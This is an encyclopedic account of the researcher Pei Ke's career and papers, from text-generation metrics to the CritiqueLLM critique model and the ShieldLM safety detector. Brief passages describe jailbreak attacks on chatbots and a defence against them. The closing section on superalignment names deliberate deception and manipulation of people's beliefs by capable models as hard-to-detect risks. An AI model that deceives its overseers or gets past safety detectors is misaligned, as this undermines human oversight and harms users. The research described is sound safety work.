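# Pei Ke (柯沛): career and research, from Tsinghua University's Conversational AI group to UESTC

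## Degrees, posts and main collaborators

Pei Ke (柯沛) is a Chinese researcher in natural language processing, the study of programs that read and write human language. Ke earned a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing and stayed as a postdoctoral researcher in the Conversational AI group (CoAI), which Minlie Huang leads in the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Ke later moved to the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu, apparently as an associate professor. The early papers, from 2018 on, are mostly about improving the text that programs write. Later papers increasingly deal with evaluating text, first with automatic scores and then with language models that criticise or check other models' output.

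Natural language generation means using a computer program to produce text, such as a summary or a reply in a dialogue. When Ke began publishing, researchers usually trained a separate neural network for each task. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It can answer questions and follow written instructions, so a single model can do many of these tasks. Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what people intend and value. In many of the papers Ke co-wrote, the word has a narrower meaning: how well a model follows users' instructions and meets their preferences.

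Generated text is hard to grade because most questions have more than one good answer. Traditional metrics compare the text with a reference answer written by a person, so they can give a good reply a low score because it uses different words. A reference-free metric scores the text without that comparison. Since the arrival of LLMs, researchers have also used one language model to grade the output of another, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may score a single answer (pointwise grading) or choose the better of two (pairwise comparison). A critique model is a language model trained to explain what is good or bad in a text, usually with a score. CritiqueLLM (2024), with Ke as first author, is one example. A safety detector, such as ShieldLM (2024), checks whether a language model's answer is harmful under stated rules.

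### From Tsinghua to UESTC

In a short biography on the speaker page *Pei Ke* on Underline, a site for recorded conference talks, Ke reports earning a PhD in computer science and technology at Tsinghua, advised by Xiaoyan Zhu and Minlie Huang, and then working with Huang as a postdoctoral researcher in the Conversational AI group. Ke lists natural language generation, dialogue systems and sentiment analysis (detecting opinion or emotion in text) as research interests.

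Those interests fall within the group's. On the CoAI website, Huang lists text generation, dialogue, question answering, reasoning with knowledge and sentiment analysis among the research interests. Huang also highlights two earlier projects, the Emotional Chatting Machine, which is a dialogue system that takes emotion into account, and a paper on bringing commonsense knowledge into conversation. The joint artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI named that paper one of seven distinguished papers in 2018, out of 710 accepted. Ke's first papers appeared in this setting and also deal with emotion and commonsense knowledge. A 2020 paper adds knowledge about the sentiment of individual words to a language model, and two others from the same year use a graph of commonsense facts to guide generation.

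Ke's Underline and GitHub pages are little help in dating Ke's departure from Tsinghua. The biography on Underline has no dates. Four of the eleven talks on that page are from the 2024 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), so the site was still adding material then, but Ke may have written the biography well before. Ke's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, also gives Tsinghua University and Beijing. The three projects at the top of it go with papers from 2020, 2021 and 2022, which suggests that Ke has not revised the profile since the move.

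*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of Ke's move, listing Ke, the fourth of five authors, at UESTC. It lists Huang, Yingkang Wang and Shiyao Cui under CoAI, and Jie Tang under Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. The five posted the paper in December 2024, so Ke had the UESTC affiliation by then and may have had it for some time already.

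By early 2025, Pei Ke was working with Ke Qin (秦科), a professor in UESTC's School of Computer Science and Engineering whose fields include natural language processing and machine reasoning. Qin's publication list on UESTC's staff page *秦科*, updated on 9 February 2025, opens with a journal article on personalised replies in dialogue systems, with Yuezhou Dong as first author, Qin second and Pei Ke third. The computer science bibliography dblp, on its page *Pei Ke*, names Shuang Liang and Guangchun Luo as the remaining authors and gives the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* as the place of publication. Researchers at different universities often write papers together, so the article alone doesn't show that Ke was in Chengdu, but it is consistent with the affiliation from December.

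The evidence for Ke's title of associate professor is weaker than the evidence for Ke's employer. The title comes from a third-party website's copy of Ke's Google Scholar profile, where researchers describe their own positions. The copy may be out of date, and it is less authoritative than a university staff list. The December 2024 affiliation does not contradict the title, since papers normally print an author's institution without the rank. In China, an associate professor ranks one step below a full professor. Qin, for example, taught at UESTC from 2006, became an associate professor in July 2012 and a professor in August 2020.

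No documentation shows when Ke began or received the doctorate, started or finished the postdoctoral post, or joined UESTC. These dates cannot be inferred from the publication record. Ke's first paper with Zhu and Huang came out in 2018, but doctoral students often publish nothing for a year or more after they enrol. Zhu was still a co-author in 2023, but advisers often keep writing with former students.

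### Co-authors

The ACL Anthology is the open archive of papers from the main conferences and journals in computational linguistics. As of December 2026, its author page for Pei Ke lists 31 papers, the first from 2018. Huang co-wrote 27 of them. The table shows how many papers Ke wrote with each of six main collaborators and the years they appeared.

| Co-author | Joint papers | Years |
|---|---|---|
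| Minlie Huang | 27 | 2018–2026 |
| Hongning Wang | 11 | 2024–2026 |
| Bosi Wen | 9 | 2024–2026 |
| Xiaoyan Zhu | 9 | 2018–2023 |
| Jie Tang | 7 | 2024–2026 |
| Ke Qin | 3 | 2026 |

Zhu and Bosi Wen each have nine papers with Ke in the Anthology, but none lists them both. Zhu's run from Ke's first publication to a 2023 paper on automatic metrics. Wen, Hongning Wang and Tang first appear in Ke's Anthology list in 2024, when the work had turned to LLMs and the number of papers rose to eight from four the year before. Wen and Tang had worked with Ke earlier, however. According to dblp, both co-wrote a 2021 paper with Ke and Zhu on EVA, a Chinese dialogue system, and Tang had also co-written a 2020 paper with Ke on the Chinese language model CPM.

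Huang co-wrote all 23 of Ke's papers in the Anthology up to the end of 2025, but only four of the eight from 2026. Ke Qin co-wrote two of the four without Huang, on finding security flaws in program code and on shortening the reasoning of language models. He did not co-write the other two, on retrieving passages for a conversation and on training agents that carry out tasks on the web. (Shuai Qin, the first author of the retrieval paper, is a different person.) Huang and Ke Qin both co-wrote one 2026 paper, a benchmark with Ke as first author.

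Each joint paper adds one to the total that Ke shares with Huang, whether it has 20 authors, like *CharacterGLM* (2024), about chatbots that play characters, or three, like a 2023 paper on a faster method of text generation. The total also doesn't show who had the ideas, ran the experiments or funded them. Ke's 27 papers with Huang fit a long supervision that grew into a lasting collaboration, but the number could equally describe a group leader who is listed as an author on most of the group's papers.

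Author order is a better guide, since in this field the person who did most of the work is usually listed first and a senior researcher is often last. Ke is first author of eight papers in the Anthology, one in each year from 2018 to 2024 and one in 2026. Zhu is last author on the 2018 and 2019 papers, Huang on the five from 2020 to 2024, and Qin on the 2026 paper. This sequence closely matches Ke's career, though some groups order their senior authors differently.

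The Anthology also covers only part of Ke's output. The 29 November 2025 version of dblp lists eight further conference papers by Ke and Huang, from general artificial intelligence and machine learning meetings such as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and from a Chinese conference on language processing. The 2025 journal article with Qin is missing from the Anthology too, so Ke and Qin have at least four joint papers, and Ke's first paper without Huang came earlier than the first one in the Anthology. dblp lists two more papers from 2025, both on model safety, which Ke wrote with Xiurui Xie, Guisong Liu and others. Xie and Liu have both published with Qin, so their co-author is probably the Ke who works at UESTC.

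Even the Anthology's counts depend on telling apart people with the same name. Four of Ke's 2024 papers list an author called Xiao Liu, and the site attributes three to one person of that name and the fourth to another. The two are probably the same person, since Jiale Cheng, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang are co-authors on all four papers. Ke's own name causes the same problem, with larger effects.

### Other authors named Pei Ke

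Several Chinese names can be written "Pei Ke" in Latin letters, so bibliographies that sort papers by the spelling of the author's name easily merge different people. The CSAuthors page *Pei Ke* lists at least 55 papers from 2010 to 2025 under a single author. This overcounts Ke's work, because at least six papers appear twice, once as a preprint (a version that authors post before formal publication) and once in conference proceedings, and five other entries seem to be by other people. All 55 entries are also in dblp, so the agreement between the two bibliographies doesn't independently confirm the attributions.

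The oldest of the five doubtful entries is a 2010 conference paper on business systems for Chinese commercial banks. The next paper under the name came eight years later and is Ke's first with Huang. The order of the names on the bank paper also suggests that it is someone else's work. dblp lists Zhang Sheng, Wang Yao-Li and Pei Ke, and since Zhang and Wang are common surnames, all three names probably put the surname first. The third author's surname would then be Pei, not Ke.

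Three more entries concern road vehicles. Two of them, a 2022 technical report and a 2023 conference paper, are about analysing security threats to vehicle software and are evidently versions of the same work. The third, also from 2023, is about the safe arrangement of software in Apollo, a platform for self-driving cars. Yuri Gil Dantas, Simon Barner, Vivek Nigam and Ulrich Schöpp co-wrote all three, but none of the four appears on any of Ke's papers about language.

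The fifth entry, *Towards Robust Perception Using Topological Invariants*, is the easiest to misattribute because Ke has since worked on safety detectors and on defences against users who try to trick a language model into harmful answers. The paper appeared in 2021 at AISafety, a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence held alongside the conference IJCAI. Its other authors, Romie Banerjee and Feng Liu, appear nowhere else among the 80 records that dblp lists under the name. Its subject also has no obvious connection with text generation, which Ke was working on at Tsinghua that year.

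These five are the only pre-2025 records in dblp that do not list Huang as a co-author, which suggests that they belong to a namesake. This is not proof, because a doctoral student can write a paper outside the group, and dblp gives no affiliations that would settle the matter. For the bank and vehicle papers, the subject, co-authors and dates leave little doubt that a namesake wrote them. The workshop paper is less clear, but a namesake is still much more likely to have written it. This may be the person who wrote about vehicles, since "perception" is also the usual word for how a self-driving car recognises its surroundings, but that is a guess. Excluding the workshop paper, Ke's earliest publications on safety date from 2023 and deal with toxic language.

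## Text generation and automatic metrics, 2018 to 2023

### Questions, statements and requests

At the time of Ke's first paper, dialogue systems often gave stock replies, and their designers had little control over whether a reply asked a question, stated something or made a request. Linguists call this property the function of a sentence. In *Generating Informative Responses with Controlled Sentence Function*, Ke, Guan and colleagues (2018) built a neural network that takes a message and a requested function and writes a reply to match both. If a user writes about being hungry, for example, the reply could be a question about breakfast or a suggestion to have dinner together.

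Function is harder to control than tone because turning a statement into a request may change the wording and word order throughout, while a single word such as "terrible" can make a sentence negative. The reply also needs content, since "Is that right?" is a question but adds nothing to the conversation.

The network has two special components. The first is a latent variable, a list of 128 numbers that represents the kind of reply to write. During training, one part of the network computes a range of likely values for these numbers from the message, the requested function and the real reply. A second part learns to produce a similar range without the reply, because no reply exists yet when the system is in use. A small classifier also predicts the function from the numbers alone, and training penalises the network when the prediction is wrong, so the numbers come to carry information about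 function. Different samples from the same range can produce different wordings, such as a yes-or-no question or one that begins with "what".

The second component, the type controller, helps to choose each word. From the latent variable and the reply so far, it estimates whether the next word should be a function-related word (such as "what" or "please"), a topic word or an ordinary word. The topic words come from a list of words that tend to appear in replies to similar messages. The network has a separate set of word probabilities for each type and combines them:

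P(word) = the sum over the three types of P(type) × P(word given that type)

Ke and colleagues trained the network on about two million replies from the Chinese social media site Weibo. They labelled about 2,000 message-reply pairs by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. By the classifier's labels, 99.2% of the network's replies had the requested function, against 98.5% for the best competing system. The same classifier had been right on only 78% of the hand-labelled test pairs, so these figures are less precise than they look. The evidence that the network's replies were more informative is stronger. Human judges preferred them on this measure in 58% to 90% of the comparisons that were not ties, depending on the function and the competing system. The network's advantage in grammar and appropriateness was smaller, and for questions it was not always statistically significant.

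### Stabilising adversarial training

Most text generators of the period were trained by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of each real next word given the real words before it. In use, however, a generator continues from its own words, including its mistakes. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were one attempt to address this mismatch. They pair the generator with a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish real sentences from generated ones. Because words are discrete, the generator cannot be trained on the discriminator's score by ordinary gradient methods. Researchers instead used policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that treats the discriminator's scores for generated sentences as rewards and makes high-scoring sentences more probable.

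This process is unstable because the generator learns from its own samples. When most of them are poor, the discriminator rejects nearly all of them, which gives the generator little information about how to improve. The rewards also vary widely between samples, so successive updates can conflict, and training sometimes collapses.

Ke, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ARAML*, trained the generator on slightly altered real sentences instead. Their method picks how many words to change and where, then fills the gaps with words that a language model rates as probable. The discriminator scores each altered sentence, and the generator learns from it by maximum likelihood, with more weight on sentences that score well:

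L = −E[W(X) · log P(X)], where W(X) is proportional to exp(D(X))

Here L is the loss that training reduces, E is the average over altered sentences X, P(X) is the probability the generator gives X, and D(X) is the discriminator's score for X. For example, if two sentences scored 1 and 0, the first would count about 2.7 times as much as the second. Even a poor generator gets usable examples, because the altered sentences stay close to real text.

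The formula comes from a change to the reinforcement learning objective. That objective, which includes a term for variety, brings the generator's distribution close to a target distribution that favours high rewards, and it measures the difference between the two on the generator's samples. ARAML reverses the measure, which requires samples from the target instead. Sampling from the target is impractical because it changes whenever the discriminator does, so ARAML samples from the fixed set of altered sentences and uses the weight W to correct for the difference between that set and the target.

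Ke and colleagues compared ARAML with other methods on a collection of image captions by measuring how well a language model trained on each method's generated sentences could predict real ones. This measure, reverse perplexity, is lower when the generated text covers the real data better. ARAML scored 35.8, maximum likelihood 38.8 and SeqGAN, an early policy-gradient system, 49.2. The standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.5 for ARAML and 2.4 for SeqGAN. Forward perplexity measures fluency by how well a language model trained on real sentences can predict the generated ones. Maximum likelihood scored 18.8 and ARAML 27.0, so ARAML's text covered the real data better but was less fluent by this measure. The plots of training stability probably understate how often training failed, since they show only the best five of many runs for each system.

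The next two first-author papers adapted general pretrained language models to narrower tasks. *SentiLARE* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) added each word's part of speech and its positive or negative meaning to the training, which raised accuracy on a standard sentiment test from 54.9% to 58.6%. *JointGT* (Ke, Ji and colleagues, 2021) generates sentences from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. It adds a component that follows those links, and the model was trained to restore missing words in the text using the graph and missing parts of the graph using the text.

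### CTRLEval: scoring text by filling in blanks

JointGT's main results relied on metrics that count overlaps with a human-written reference. Such metrics are reasonable when the text has to express a fixed set of facts, but they work poorly for controlled text generation, where a system receives an opening such as "The book" and a label such as "positive" and may continue in many ways. *CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proposed a metric for this task that needs neither references nor training on human ratings.

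The metric relies on PEGASUS, a language model that learned during pretraining to restore sentences missing from a document. If PEGASUS gives a high probability to a removed passage after processing the rest of the text, the passage fits its surroundings. CTRLEval turns each aspect of quality into several such tasks and combines the results:

S = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

Each s is the score from one fill-in-the-blank task, and each β is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1 for coherence and for attribute relevance.

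To measure coherence, the metric removes each sentence in turn and takes the logarithm of the probability that PEGASUS assigns to it. The closer this negative value is to zero, the better the sentence fits. Sentences with rare words get more weight, because specific sentences affect the quality of a text more than bland ones. To measure consistency with the opening, the metric uses two tasks, predicting the continuation from the opening and the opening from the continuation.

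The metric scores attribute relevance, the match with the requested label, by adding a phrase such as "It was" and a blank to the text, then comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. Since the result may depend on the phrase, Ke and colleagues used 72 combinations of phrases and label words for sentiment and 32 for topic. A combination gets more weight when PEGASUS assigns its label words a higher probability in the blank.

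An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose a text about a museum has three sentences with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and log probabilities of −1.5, −2.0 and −1.8. Its coherence score is (0.3 × −1.5) + (0.2 × −2.0) + (0.5 × −1.8) = −1.75. If the last sentence is replaced with one about tractor repairs, the new sentence is hard to predict from the other two, and they are slightly harder to predict from it. The log probabilities might fall to −1.9, −2.2 and −4.0, which lowers the score to −3.01 with the same weights. For attribute relevance, if "good" has a probability of 0.06 and "bad" 0.02, that task gives a positive label a score of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75.

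To test the metric, Ke and colleagues collected 1,320 texts from four generation systems and had people rate each one five times per aspect. The table gives the Pearson correlations between CTRLEval's scores and the average ratings, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means none.

| Aspect | Sentiment-controlled texts | Topic-controlled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Consistency | 0.32 | 0.23 |
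| Attribute relevance | 0.29 | 0.52 |

For coherence and consistency, the best competing metrics reached correlations of 0.39 and 0.27 on the sentiment texts and 0.16 and 0.19 on the topic texts. CTRLEval was thus the best metric in the comparison but still a weak substitute for human judges, since even its correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in their ratings. Some of the remaining variation comes from disagreement among the judges, whose agreement was about 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

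The fill-in-the-blank design contributed to the result. When Ke and colleagues kept PEGASUS but used the input format of an earlier metric, BARTScore, the correlation for coherence on the topic texts fell from 0.24 to 0.12. Replacing the weights with a plain average lowered that correlation only to 0.23, but lowered the correlation for consistency from 0.23 to 0.19. A more basic problem is that predictable text is not always good, and the extra weight on rare words only partly corrects for this.

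### DecompEval: asking about each sentence

A CTRLEval score is also hard to interpret. The coherence calculation produces a value for each sentence, but a reader can't tell from a log probability of −4 whether the sentence is acceptable. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the blanks with plain questions to FLAN-T5, a language model trained to follow written instructions. Like CTRLEval, it requires no training on human ratings.

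To judge the coherence of a reply, DecompEval first asks whether sentence 1 is a coherent response to the conversation. It records "yes" if the model gives that word a higher probability than "no", and otherwise records "no". The question and answer then become part of the input for the question about sentence 2, and so on. Finally, the method asks about the whole reply, with all the earlier answers in view, and computes:

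score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

In one of the paper's examples, two people are discussing a crab feast with 100 gallons of soup. The generated reply remarks on the amount of soup, asks whether the other person means a certain concert, and then names a performer. DecompEval's answers for these three sentences are yes, no and yes, and its overall score is 0.855. CTRLEval's score for the same reply is −4.768. With DecompEval, a reader can see that the question about the concert lowered the score and can disagree with individual answers. For example, the last "yes" is doubtful because that sentence is about the same concert.

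Ke and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 news summaries from the SummEval benchmark and 360 dialogue replies from Topical-Chat. For both the method and CTRLEval, the table shows the Spearman correlation between the scores and human ratings, which measures how closely the two rankings agree.

| Task and quality | CTRLEval | DecompEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.217 | 0.341 |
| Summaries: consistency with the source | 0.301 | 0.455 |
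| Summaries: fluency | 0.132 | 0.285 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.196 | 0.355 |
| Dialogue: naturalness | 0.254 | 0.435 |
| Dialogue: coherence | 0.313 | 0.435 |
| Dialogue: engagingness | 0.412 | 0.467 |
| Dialogue: groundedness in given facts | 0.251 | 0.659 |

DecompEval had the highest correlation of all the untrained metrics in every row of the results. It is not entirely reference-free, because it judges a summary's relevance by comparing it with a human-written summary. For fluency, consistency and engagingness, it averages or adds up the results for single sentences instead of asking a final question.

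UniEval, a metric trained for the task, did better than DecompEval on data like its training data. The version trained on summaries averaged 0.474 on SummEval, compared with 0.359 for DecompEval. On dialogue, the same version averaged only 0.315, while DecompEval averaged 0.499. DecompEval is therefore most useful for a new task with no human ratings to train on.

Much of the improvement over CTRLEval seems to come from the language model. The main tests used a version of FLAN-T5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while CTRLEval's PEGASUS has 568 million. With a 780-million-parameter version, DecompEval scored below CTRLEval on three of the four dialogue qualities and above it only on groundedness. The questions about single sentences contributed less to the improvement and are mainly useful as evidence for the reader. Removing them lowered the larger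 version's dialogue correlations by 0.016 to 0.036.

That evidence is useful but not fully reliable. Three graduate students answered 200 of the sentence questions for each of four dialogue qualities, and the model agreed with their majority answer more than 70% of the time for every quality. Many of its errors involved generic sentences such as "That is true," which the model tended to accept and the students tended to reject. The paper also lists two limits of the method. Someone has to write a question for each quality by hand, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test a model larger than 3 billion parameters.

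### What large language models changed

LLMs soon made much of this specialised machinery unnecessary, because users can ask for a question or a request without a type controller. Early results for LLM-as-a-judge were mixed. According to the survey *GPTEval* (2023), ChatGPT slightly outperformed the best version of BARTScore on SummEval but did worse on another set of news summaries. By late 2023, a method that used GPT-4 as the judge scored highest on every quality measured in SummEval, according to tests in *X-Eval* (2023).

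Breaking a judgement into small yes-or-no questions is still useful with these stronger models. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), for example, a judge model checks a generated question against five yes-or-no criteria, and the share of "yes" answers is part of the training reward. LLMs can also explain a grade in words, which Ke and colleagues worked on next in CritiqueLLM.

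## Critique models, safety detection and alignment, 2023 to 2024

### CritiqueLLM and the problem of vague critiques

DecompEval's yes-or-no answers show which sentences lowered a score, but not why. A critique model writes out its reasons. GPT-4 could do this in 2023, but users had to pay OpenAI for each judgement, send it their text and rely on a sometimes unstable service. Several groups therefore trained smaller models on judgements they collected by asking GPT-4 directly.

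In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) argued that such models write vague critiques, especially without a reference answer. Without a reference to compare against, a critic tends to make general remarks, such as that a reply is clear and relevant, instead of pointing to the fact or step that the answer gets wrong. Good and mediocre answers then get similar critiques and scores, and a small model trained on these examples learns to write vague critiques too.

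The paper appeared at ACL 2024. Ke is the first of its twelve authors and is credited as an equal contributor with Bosi Wen, Zhuoer Feng and Xiao Liu. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, where six of the authors were interns, paid for the computing and annotation. Two Chinese programmes for postdoctoral researchers also funded the work, which fits Ke's post at the time.

Eval-Instruct, the paper's method for producing better training data, starts with the easiest setting, in which GPT-4 grades a single answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers collected questions from ten kinds of task, including mathematics, writing and role play, and answers from ten language models of varying quality. They checked GPT-4's answer to each question by hand, corrected it where necessary and used it as a "pseudo-reference". GPT-4 then graded the models' answers against the pseudo-references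 and explained each score.

GPT-4 next rewrote these critiques for the harder settings, using two kinds of prompt. With the pairwise prompt, GPT-4 received separate critiques of two answers and had to check them and write a comparison. With the reference-free prompt, it had to remove direct comparisons with the reference but keep the details that came from it. Suppose an answer gives 1935 as the year a bridge opened. The original critique might be "The date differs from the reference, which gives 1937", and the rewritten one "The date is wrong, because the bridge opened in 1937". The rewritten critique is just as specific, but it can be used to train a model to judge answers without a reference.

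GPT-4 can produce a reference-free comparison of two answers by writing the comparison either before or after removing the reference. The researchers did both and kept the results only when the two verdicts matched, which eliminated 7.7% of these data. To create CritiqueLLM, they then trained ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, on roughly 35,800 critiques of single answers and pairs, with and without references.

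### How close CritiqueLLM came to GPT-4

The main test used AlignBench (2024), a benchmark of 683 Chinese questions in eight categories that measures how well language models serve Chinese users. Xiao Liu is its first author, and Ke is the eighth of eighteen. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Pei Ke*, each question has a human-verified reference answer, and a language model rates new answers and explains its ratings. A fixed benchmark becomes less useful once its questions enter models' training data, and Ke has since worked on benchmarks whose questions change.

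Ke and colleagues compared CritiqueLLM's scores with human scores for answers from eight models on AlignBench. They also tested its choices between pairs of answers on AlignBench and two other datasets, AUTO-J and LLMEval. CritiqueLLM's training data covered tasks similar to AlignBench's and included AUTO-J's training set, so LLMEval best tests how it handles unfamiliar material.

The table gives Pearson correlations for scores and agreement rates for pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if it was the same both times and matched the human preference.

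| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | CritiqueLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single answers, with reference | 0.443 | 0.629 | 0.555 |
| Scores for single answers, no reference | 0.292 | 0.523 | 0.366 |
| Average scores of the eight models, with reference | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Average scores of the eight models, no reference | 0.778 | 0.997 | 0.954 |
| AlignBench pairs, no reference | 39.6% | 70.3% | 58.8% |
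| AUTO-J pairs, no reference | 42.7% | 62.3% | 50.9% |
| LLMEval pairs, no reference | 40.1% | 51.0% | 50.7% |

CritiqueLLM did better than ChatGPT and all the open models in the comparison, including some much larger ones. It was comparable to GPT-4 mainly at ranking whole models, which is easier because averaging each model's scores over hundreds of answers cancels out many individual errors. GPT-4 was clearly better at scoring single answers, particularly without a reference, the setting Eval-Instruct was most meant to improve. CritiqueLLM and GPT-4 were nearly level on LLMEval, but only because GPT-4 did much worse there than on the other pairs.

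To test Eval-Instruct more directly, the researchers compared CritiqueLLM with a version trained on GPT-4's direct judgements. GPT-4 chose the better critique in 100 cases, and people checked its choices. CritiqueLLM's critiques were rated better than the other version's and about as good as GPT-4's. Training on explanations also improved the verdicts. In tests without a reference, removing the explanations from training lowered agreement on AlignBench pairs from 58.8% to 51.6%.

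In another experiment, ChatGPT used critiques to revise its own AlignBench answers, and GPT-4 graded the original and revised versions against references. The average score rose from 6.385 to 6.545 with GPT-4's critiques and to 6.530 with CritiqueLLM's, but fell to 6.300 with ChatGPT's own. The effect of CritiqueLLM's feedback varied widely by task. It raised the score for professional knowledge from 5.824 to 6.765, but lowered the scores for mathematics, logical reasoning and advanced Chinese understanding. Among the failures, the researchers found misleading comments about the reasoning in the answers. They also found that critiques could not easily improve models that already answered well.

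Open-source critique models commonly make factual errors, according to tests with *MetaCritique*. This method, introduced in *The Critique of Critique* (2024), splits a critique into small units of information so that an evaluator can assess it in detail. Eval-Instruct might encourage factual errors, because CritiqueLLM has to recall facts that GPT-4 could take from a reference. Ke and colleagues warn that CritiqueLLM, like other judges of its kind, tends to favour text from the model it is based on. They recommend using several judges built on different models.

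The comparison with GPT-4 is dated because it used a version from November 2023. Critique models have also improved. IF-Critic (2026), which Ke co-wrote, did better than Gemini-3-Pro at judging whether answers follow instructions, according to its abstract on *Pei Ke*.

### ShieldLM: safety rules that developers can choose

Judging safety is difficult partly because people disagree about what is safe. In *ShieldLM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) first tested existing detectors on about 1,800 answers from a public dataset, and even GPT-4 matched the human labels only 65.1% of the time. Of the 50 GPT-4 disagreements they examined, 42% involved controversial cases, such as a model changing the subject after a user expresses a prejudiced opinion. Under a strict standard, that answer is unsafe because it leaves the prejudice unchallenged, but under a loose standard it is safe.

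ShieldLM lets a developer choose the safety standard. It takes a conversation and, optionally, a list of rules, and returns a verdict followed by an explanation. The paper appeared in Findings of EMNLP 2024, with Ke sixth of eleven authors. Zhexin Zhang and Yida Lu are co-first authors and Huang is the corresponding author, so Ke probably had a smaller part in this work than in CritiqueLLM.

Zhang and colleagues collected 14,387 pairs of questions and answers in Chinese and English. The questions came from existing sets designed to provoke harmful replies, and the answers came from a range of language models. Annotators labelled each answer safe, unsafe or controversial, covering six kinds of harm:

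- toxicity
- bias
- physical and mental harm
- illegal and unethical activities
- privacy and property
- sensitive topics

For each controversial answer, the annotator also wrote a strict rule that would classify it as unsafe and a loose rule that would classify it as safe. GPT-4 then wrote explanations to fit the human labels and rules.

The researchers used 13,252 of the pairs to train Qwen-14B-Chat, an open language model, and kept 1,135 for testing. The model learned to judge the same controversial answer differently depending on the rule. A developer's list may contain many rules that are irrelevant to a given conversation, so the researchers added irrelevant rules to about half of the training examples. This taught the model to find the rule that applied.

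They tested ShieldLM on their own test set and three from earlier work. One of those three, Implicit Toxicity, comes from a 2023 paper, with Ke as second author, on harmful text without obviously offensive words. The table shows how often each detector's classification matched the human label.

| Test set | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 | ShieldLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldLM's own | 68.6% | 79.2% | 89.3% |
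| Red Team | 72.5% | 82.7% | 85.0% |
| Implicit Toxicity | 51.3% | 73.8% | 80.4% |
| DiaSafety | 61.5% | 67.8% | 71.6% |

ShieldLM had the highest accuracy on all four sets, but its lead was smaller on the three outside sets and depended partly on rules the researchers wrote for them. Without those rules, ShieldLM's average accuracy on the outside sets fell from 79.0% to 73.7%, while GPT-4's fell from 74.8% to 70.0%. On Red Team, ShieldLM scored 76.8% without the rules, well below GPT-4's 82.0%.

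The evidence that ShieldLM follows rules is stronger. In the controversial cases, it reached the right verdict 88.6% of the time under loose rules and 93.4% under strict ones. GPT-4 did almost as well under loose rules, at 87.1%, but applied strict rules correctly only half the time. This difference matters when a developer uses a detector to estimate another model's safety. In a trial with 420 answers from ChatGLM3-6B, people judged 74.3% safe under strict rules. ShieldLM's estimate was 78.1% and GPT-4's was 86.4%.

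The explanations are less informative about how ShieldLM reaches a verdict. The researchers checked 200 explanations and found that most were reasonable and consistent with the verdicts. But ShieldLM gives its verdict first, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict and may be a justification after the fact. Putting the explanation first lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on the test set. Training without explanations also lowered accuracy, by about four or five points, so they are useful in training even though the verdict comes first.

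ShieldLM may fail when a judgement requires expert knowledge, such as whether a biological procedure is safe, and its training data do not cover manipulation or attempts by a model to gain power. The comparison used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it does not show how ShieldLM would perform against current models.

A detector like ShieldLM checks an answer after a model has written it. Another 2024 paper, with Zhexin Zhang as first author and Ke as third of six, describes a method meant to prevent the model from writing harmful answers by prioritizing safety over helpfulness. According to its abstract on *Pei Ke*, instructing ChatGPT to follow this priority reduced the success rate of attacks from 66.4% to 3.6%, and training Llama2-13B to follow it reduced the rate from 71.0% to 6.6%. ChatGPT dates from 2022 and Llama2-13B from 2023, and good results against known attacks do not guarantee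 protection from attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Joint papers on AI risk and oversight

Ke has also co-written two general papers about language models. Neither lists who wrote which passages, so readers cannot separate Ke's views on risk from those of the other authors.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave an early assessment of the chatbot in *ChatGPT*, a short comment in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*. Jie Zhou of Fudan University is first author and Ke is second of five. They submitted it in February 2023 and it went online that month, but the printed issue is from January 2024. They described ChatGPT as the first single language model to handle such a variety of open tasks well, and also discussed its weaknesses and its implications for trustworthy AI. Later evidence from CritiqueLLM suggests that this praise was too broad, at least for oversight,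 because ChatGPT agreed with human preferences on only about 40% of pairs and its criticism of its own answers made them slightly worse.

The position paper on superalignment by Huang and colleagues deals with these questions at more length. Superalignment, a term introduced by OpenAI, refers to aligning models that are more capable than people. The usual way to align a model with human preferences is to train it to maximise:

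E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to question x, and E is the average over questions and answers. P is the model in training, and P₀ is the model before this stage. KL measures how far P has moved from P₀, and β sets the penalty for that movement. A separate model usually learns the reward from people's choices between answers, so the method works well only if people can recognise the better answer. Huang and colleagues argue that people often cannot do this when a task is too hard for experts or the model is more capable than they are. They therefore define superalignment as learning from unreliable labels on a large scale.

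Their main claim about risk is that more intelligent models will be harder to predict and control. They call bias and misinformation "low-order" problems because the harm is visible in the text. "High-order" problems, such as deliberate deception and the manipulation of people's beliefs, are harder to detect and may require long-term evaluation. One objection is that the paper has no experiments on these dangers. Another is that it relies on benchmark results as evidence of superhuman ability, while warning that they may be too high because models have trained on the test questions. The second objection has less force now that models are much more capable than in 2024.

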